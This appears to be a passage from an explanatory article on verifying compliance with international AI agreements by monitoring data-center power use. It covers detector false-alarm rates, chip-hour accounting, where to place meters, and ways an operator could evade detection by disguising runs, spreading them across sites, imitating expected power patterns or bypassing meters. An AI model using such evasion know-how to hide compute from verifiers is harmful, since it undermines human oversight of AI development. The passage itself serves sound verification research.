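Household appliances also change more slowly than AI computing. A new kettle heats water in much the same way as an old one, while AI companies often change their processors, models and software. Each major change could require new recordings and a review of the code.

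A facility may also run several jobs, including fine-tuning or small training runs that the agreement allows. Kimpson, Baker and Graham explain that a verifier would need to measure energy use to tell these apart from a prohibited run, but such measurements give only a weak bound on the amount of computing if the operator is trying to deceive the verifier.

The workload a detector has to identify may change. Scher and Thiergart suggest that most of the cost of training could one day come from using existing models to generate text for new ones to learn from. Most of the power for "training" would then go to inference, which a detector designed to find synchronized training steps would miss. Developers might also spread a run across several small sites, or need less computing to produce a dangerous model. The household precedent is therefore a poor guide to how long a working detector would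 remain useful.

### How many flags would be correct?

In the simulation, the detector found at least 96% of training runs whose operators weren't hiding them, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even with these results, most flags would be wrong if training were rare.

Suppose training occurs in one of every thousand five-minute windows. Of 100,000 windows, 100 contain training, and the detector flags 96 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 windows. Only 96 of the 1,095 flags, about 9%, are correct.

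| Windows that contain training | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

Even a compliant site would produce about three false alarms a day. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which reviews ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of power. Monitoring all of them would produce roughly 1,000 to 3,800 false alarms a day, more than any inspectorate could investigate.

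Combining windows helps because a training run lasts for days or months. If one of 1,000 sites trained continuously and the others never did, each compliant site would average about three flags from its 288 windows a day, while the training site would have about 276. The verifier could ignore any site with fewer than 15 flags in a day. If errors were independent, this rule would wrongly single out one of the 999 compliant sites less than once every eight years.

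Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a similar counting rule, which raised false alarms on 2 of 2,000 simulated days. However, the verifier has to fix the observation length in advance, and the rule caught fewer disguised runs than their method of multiplying evidence from successive windows.

Errors at a real site are unlikely to be independent, because equipment with a steady cycle can keep triggering flags. In the extreme case, 1% of compliant sites might have such equipment and trigger a flag in every window, while the rest never trigger one. The false-alarm rate would still average 1%, but about ten compliant sites would look like the training site. Only about one in eleven suspicious sites, or 9% again, would be training, and watching for another month wouldn't improve that.

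Real sites probably fall between these two cases. Combining windows removes random errors, but a verifier needs other evidence, such as an equipment inspection, to resolve persistent ones. Missed detections can also persist, because a run's rhythm and the loads around it may stay the same all day. For some of the disguised runs in the simulation, the evidence didn't grow with time, so longer observation wouldn't have caught them.

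### How verification proposals use power measurements

Proposals for verifying AI agreements generally combine power measurements with other evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes energy monitoring among ten methods for finding unauthorized data centers and training runs. It classifies energy monitoring as a method a country could use without the other side's permission, for example by obtaining electricity grid data through espionage. As a precedent, it cites economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption.

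Wasil and colleagues argue that a facility's total energy use gives a rough estimate of how many operations it performed, but they caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. They would therefore combine energy data with satellite images, customs and financial records, whistleblowers and inspections, so that each method covers some of the others' weaknesses.

High power draw alone doesn't show that a facility is running AI. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 10,000 processors equivalent to Nvidia's H100 draw about 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals can also be large, continuous loads. Power monitoring also requires the utility's help, which may be unavailable in a country that opposes the investigation.

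Scher and Thiergart focus on data centers that the verifier already knows about. The operator keeps a registry of its jobs, and a data center that both sides trust reruns parts of them to check the records. Power readings can also help check the registry, while inspections and cameras confirm that nobody has moved or altered the chips. The aim is to show that too little unexplained chip time remains for a prohibited training run.

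They consider limits on communication between groups of chips more promising than power readings. In their example of a language model with 405 billion parameters, ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much data per second between groups as inference. Methods that reduce this communication could lower that ratio to about 150. Even then, a limit could permit text inference but make large training runs very slow.

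Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses sensors outside the chips to measure quantities such as power. The others use security features in the chips, devices that record data traveling between chips, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Even the sensor layer doesn't rely on power alone, because the verifier also has to repeat parts of the work the operator declared to confirm the declarations.

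The simplest of their three ways to use the sensors is to count how many hours the chips were active. The verifier then calculates how much of that time the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

Suppose 10,000 chips are active for five days, for a total of 1.2 million chip-hours. Each chip's peak is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the verifier assumes that an efficient job achieves 50% of this. If the operator declares 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, they account for 1 million chip-hours and leave 200,000 unexplained. The operator may have run a hidden job, or its declared job may have achieved 42% of the peak instead of 50%. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency.

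A verifier could instead estimate the number of operations by multiplying energy use by the chip's operations per joule. This requires a more accurate meter and a good model of the chip, because the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation, memory use and cooling. The remaining approach is to compare the detailed pattern of power with the pattern expected from the declared work. This requires the most capable sensors, and Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to imitate the expected pattern.

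All these estimates have errors, so Baker and colleagues consider external sensors best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. They expect the tolerable amount to shrink as dangerous capabilities require less computing, unless society becomes better at withstanding the harm.

### Where to put the meter

Metering closer to the processors gives more detail but requires more equipment and access. The table compares the options for 10,000 processors, eight per server.

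| Location | Meters needed | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site supply | A few | Covers every machine on the supply | Includes cooling, and batteries may have smoothed the signal |
| Row or rack | Tens to hundreds | Excludes most other equipment | Batteries inside the racks may still smooth the signal |
| Server | 1,250 | Shows which servers are active | Requires access throughout the facility |
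| Processor | 10,000 | Allows detailed classification | May require changes to the servers |

The site supply is the natural place to look for one large, synchronized run. Its meter can take readings far less often than the meters researchers have used on single processors. The site meter can also help check the rack meters. If their readings add up to much less than the site's total, and cooling can't explain the difference, some machines may be running without a meter.

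Rack meters are more useful when a facility runs several jobs or smooths its power draw before it reaches the supply. They exclude overlapping loads, as the floor-level meter on the Delhi campus did for an air handler. Server meters are suited to counting active chip-hours, and Baker and colleagues suggest placing them on the units that distribute power to the servers.

The verifier has to make sure that electricity can't bypass the meters, wherever they are. Baker and colleagues recommend seals that reveal tampering and inspections for hidden cables and generators. To protect the operator's secrets, inspectors could read the meters' records on site under supervision, as international nuclear inspectors do.

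Processor meters could match individual workloads to reference recordings, but monitoring many processors would produce many false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, 10,000 processors would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. A large training run should set off thousands of monitors together, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms. But a software update that changed every processor's power pattern at once would also set off the monitors together.
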